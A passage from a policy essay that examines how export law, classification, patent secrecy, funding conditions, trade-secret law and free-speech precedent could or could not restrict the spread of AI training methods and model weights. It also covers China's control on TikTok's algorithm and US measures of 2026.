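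Other parts of the comparison don't fit. The plutonium design was a single idea that a country could copy once and rely on for years, whereas new AI methods keep replacing old ones. If AI progress comes mainly from building larger models, there may be no comparable idea to steal. The Soviet Union also couldn't buy access to an American bomb and learn from its behaviour, as a lab can with a rival's model.

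Stolen AI methods are also much easier to check than stolen bomb designs. A lab that hears about a new training method can often try it on a small model within days. The leaders of the Soviet bomb project feared execution if their first test failed, and they trusted the stolen design partly because two spies had independently supplied it.

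## What the law can and cannot restrict

Labs can test a leaked method quickly, so a legal restriction has to take effect before the method leaks. The US government has several ways to do this, but most apply to things more tangible than ideas.

| Instrument | What it can reach | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Export law | Unpublished know-how, code and weights, including when someone shares them with a foreign national inside the United States | Anything already public |
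| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls, in any form | A private lab's own discoveries |
| Invention Secrecy Act | An idea described in a US patent application | An idea nobody tries to patent |
| Funding conditions | Papers and code from a government-funded project | Privately funded work |
| Trade-secret law | A person or company that takes or misuses a secret | Anyone who finds the method independently |
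| June 2026 order to Anthropic | Access to two models as an online service | The methods behind them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Building or running certain AI systems | Apparently, papers about how to build them |

### Export law stops at publication

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on sending commercial technology abroad. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. But information falls outside the rules once someone makes it public without restricting its further spread. This exclusion covers journal articles, open conference talks and posts on public websites. It also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign reviewer in the hope of publishing it, and the regulation lists algorithms among the things such a submission may contain.

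A second exclusion protects fundamental research before it is public. Research qualifies if scientists ordinarily publish that kind of work, and if the researchers intend to publish their results and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Both companies and universities can use this exclusion. If a lab decides to keep a result to itself, the result becomes subject to the EAR. Export law therefore applies to methods that labs are already trying to keep secret, and no longer applies once they publish them.

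The rules on unpublished methods also apply inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but many AI researchers at American labs are on temporary visas. A strict control on training methods could stop them from discussing those methods with their own colleagues.

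Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an item needs a licence only if it is on a control list or if its destination, user or purpose triggers the requirement. No list entry currently covers AI training methods in general. In 2018 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, asked the public whether it should control broad categories such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. In January 2020 it added a much narrower control, requiring a licence for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

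The exclusion for published information also has exceptions. Since 2020, a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun has stayed under the EAR even after someone posts it online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for some AI files, but this would be harder for a paper that explains a method to people.

### FlashAttention before and after publication

In early 2022 the FlashAttention researchers at Stanford and Buffalo had a working method but had not yet written a paper. They meant to publish, so their work was almost certainly fundamental research. They could therefore discuss it with foreign students and with the Google researchers who had a similar idea, and send a draft to reviewers abroad.

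If a company had made the same discovery and kept it secret, the EAR would have covered the method, but probably in the catch-all category for unlisted items. The company could have explained it to a Chinese employee or sent it to most Chinese firms without a licence. It would have needed a licence to send the method to Huawei, which has been on the US Entity List of restricted foreign organisations since 2019. BIS could also have imposed a licence requirement by writing to the company, but only if BIS knew about the method and saw why it mattered.

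The researchers posted the paper and released their code in May 2022. From then on anyone could use them, including Huawei, whose Ascend chips now have their own version. If someone later showed Huawei's engineers an unpublished improvement, the rules would apply only to that improvement.

Export law can also restrict what people do. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if no controlled technology is transferred. A similar rule could stop Americans from working on training runs at Chinese labs. This is one of the more plausible ways to restrict methods because it would cover the tacit skill that papers leave out. However, it wouldn't bind researchers from other countries.

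### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export control on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence to export their weights to any country. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that nobody could export them to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

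The rule exempted published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free to download. But it meant that each stronger open release, from any country, would shrink the set of controlled models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption for published weights left most open AI development outside the rule. A developer could also escape the control by publishing a model's weights, and nothing stopped it from publishing the training method.

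On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for about 18 months, until the chip rule of November 2026 removed the weights category.

### Encryption code and the bomb article

The First Amendment limits how far the government could restrict the publication of algorithmic advances. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence because US law then treated encryption software as a munition, and he sued.

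In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal trial court and then, in May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Bernstein. The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that requiring them to get a licence first was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before anyone publishes it. The panel expressly did not extend this to all software. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did, and no final ruling followed.

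In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because researchers write them as readable text and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which are closer to object code (the version of a program that a machine runs) because people don't communicate by reading billions of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building speech safeguards into any licensing system for weights either way.

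Other courts have let the government restrict more. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is partly speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could use the same argument against a ready-to-run training program. The argument would work less well against a description of the idea, and a skilled engineer can implement something as simple as FlashAttention's update rule from a description alone.

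*United States v. Progressive* (1979) shows how strong a case the government needs to block publication of a technical description. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted no matter who produces it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one sooner.

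The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no higher court ruled on whether the order had been lawful.

Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would face the same test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Immediacy would be hard to prove, because a paper on a better training method harms nobody until someone with chips, data and engineers has spent months applying it. That was also true of Morland's article, and Warren still blocked it. But he had a statute written for nuclear secrets and a weapon whose effects nobody disputed, and a judge asked to suppress a machine-learning paper would have neither. Mark and Scher's conclusion is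 somewhat more credible because they favour restrictions, and Scher is also a lead author of MIRI's draft treaty.

### Classification, patents and public money

The executive order that governs ordinary classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They can classify a method that a lab develops under a defence contract, but not one that it develops with its own money. Changing this would require a new law from Congress, and Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model.

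The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private ideas. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who discloses it anyway can go to prison for up to two years. Around 6,000 such orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had developed in ordinary academic research. The government withdrew the order after he protested publicly.

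Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, about three weeks before it posted the paper, so the Act could have been used to restrict the design only briefly. An official would have had to recognise within those weeks that a translation system was going to transform the whole field. The Act is of little use against the methods that labs guard most closely, because a lab that wants secrecy can choose not to apply for a patent.

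Funding conditions are a more practical tool for the government. An agency that pays for research can ask to review papers before publication, and a researcher who agrees may also lose the fundamental-research exclusion. The Supreme Court has ruled that the government can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project, but it has considerable freedom to do so within the project. FlashAttention had grants from several federal agencies, including military ones, so such conditions could have applied to it. But Stanford generally refuses contracts that restrict publication, and frontier labs pay for their own experiments. These conditions would mainly affect universities, which produced only 7 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

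### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law lets a company enforce its secrecy. Under US federal law, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Adopting RAND's security levels would therefore help a lab in court as well as protect it from theft. The law expressly permits reverse engineering and independent discovery. If a rival works out a lab's method from its product, the lab has no claim unless the rival broke a contract or used other improper means.

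The best-known AI prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Between 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

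Prosecutors had unusually clear evidence because Ding had moved documents. Someone who leaves a company with a short idea in their head may be breaking the same law, but that is much harder to prove. Under federal law, a court also can't stop people from taking a new job merely because of what they know. So the law discourages the theft of a codebase or a dataset more effectively than it stops methods from spreading as researchers change employers. It also doesn't let the government stop a company from publishing its own secrets.

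### China's controls on algorithms

China has gone further than the United States in naming algorithms as controlled exports. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. One was technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which plainly described the system that chooses videos on TikTok, so ByteDance would need a licence to transfer it.

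The restriction gave Beijing a veto over the sale. When a deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company and licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it. The new company agreed to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The restriction was fairly successful at keeping one company's working system under national control.

China's export control on recommendation technology worked because it targeted a particular company's code and trained system, and that company had a great deal to lose by disobeying. The control didn't keep recommendation methods in China, and was probably never meant to. In 2022 ByteDance engineers published a paper describing Monolith, a recommendation system they had built, along with code. Companies such as Google and Meta already had excellent systems of their own.

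Beijing considered a wider restriction in 2026. According to Sinica Podcast, the Financial Times reported in July that the commerce ministry was talking to large technology companies about tighter controls on sending model weights and training data abroad. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the controls might include open-weight models. But in July Xi Jinping also called for China to "encourage open source and openness".

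Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in mid-August that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Webster points out that Xi called for both in the same speech, although some observers took his line on openness as a decision in favour of open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so by then no general ban was stopping China's best open models from leaving the country. Beijing may still prefer to decide case by case, as it did with TikTok.

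### Washington's measures of 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check each user's nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic first got permission to offer Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies (Kitson, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, 2026). The government then lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

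Commerce claimed that giving someone access to a model was itself an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this legal theory novel, and the Harvard Law Review essay finds it weak. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had said that potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release.

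The Commerce Department's best reply is that a rival can use distillation to extract some of a model's abilities from enough of its answers. The essay compares this with recovering source code from object code. That is also possible with a lot of work, but the rules on deemed exports exempt object code. A software company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

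The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a broader complaint, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent standard for using it. A similar letter could in principle require a licence for an unpublished training method, and the company that received it would have little idea how to get the requirement lifted.

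Also in June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these reviews. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing. The framework reportedly left out American open-weight models, at least until one makes a leap in capability.

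The testing is officially voluntary, but some in the industry thought it risky to release a model without it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and noted in mid-October that the government still hadn't published the framework. Exempting open-weight models is odd if the aim is safety, because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, but not published weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exemption to an industry campaign that began as opposition to a ban on Chinese models. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues there is no reason to excuse open models from safety requirements.

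That campaign responded to threats from Washington over alleged distillation by Chinese companies. By late July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some of them on the Entity List. The legal site Lawfare reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Other proposals would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban on open weights. He supported compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to *Responsibility follows control*.

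Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but it wouldn't stop them from downloading its Kimi model, because export law deals with what leaves the country. Sanctions could restrict more, but the law that authorizes them bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a developer would argue that model weights qualify. Separate rules on foreign technology in American networks were designed for imports. They could plausibly keep Chinese models out of government contractors and large cloud services, but could hardly keep them off private laptops.

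### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

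The summary doesn't mention research papers, teaching or published methods. Its prohibitions apply to building and running systems, so a researcher could apparently still publish a better way to train one. But a broad definition of "development" could include the experiments required for a good paper.

The bill covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. If a model fell just short of that level and someone published a cheap post-training method that would lift it over, the model might become illegal even though its developer had changed nothing. The paper describing the method would stay legal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban, even by its sponsors' account.

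Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. That ban would come closer to restricting research on methods, though it would apply to AI systems doing the research and not to human researchers. None of the American measures of 2026, as officials and sponsors have described them, restricts a method that is already public.

### What export controls can do once weights are public

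Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The likeliest chokepoints are the things a user still needs after downloading a model. Serving a large model to millions of people and training its successor both take many advanced chips. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies at this chokepoint, and would affect Moonshot no matter how many people already have a copy of Kimi. The same reasoning applies to published methods.

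Companies that host models are another possible point of control. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that responsibility should often rest with firms that provide access, although it also calls for the government to abandon export controls that don't work. A cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer, but it can't stop someone from running the model on their own machine. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity. That would end open access and still do little about domestic misuse.

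The best objection to restricting a model is that people can often get its capability elsewhere, as R Street Institute argued about Mythos. A hacker or a small terrorist group needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers. R Street Institute adds that the Japanese developer Sakana AI reported matching both Mythos and Fable with Fugu, a system that coordinates several other models and that Sakana designed to get around access restrictions.
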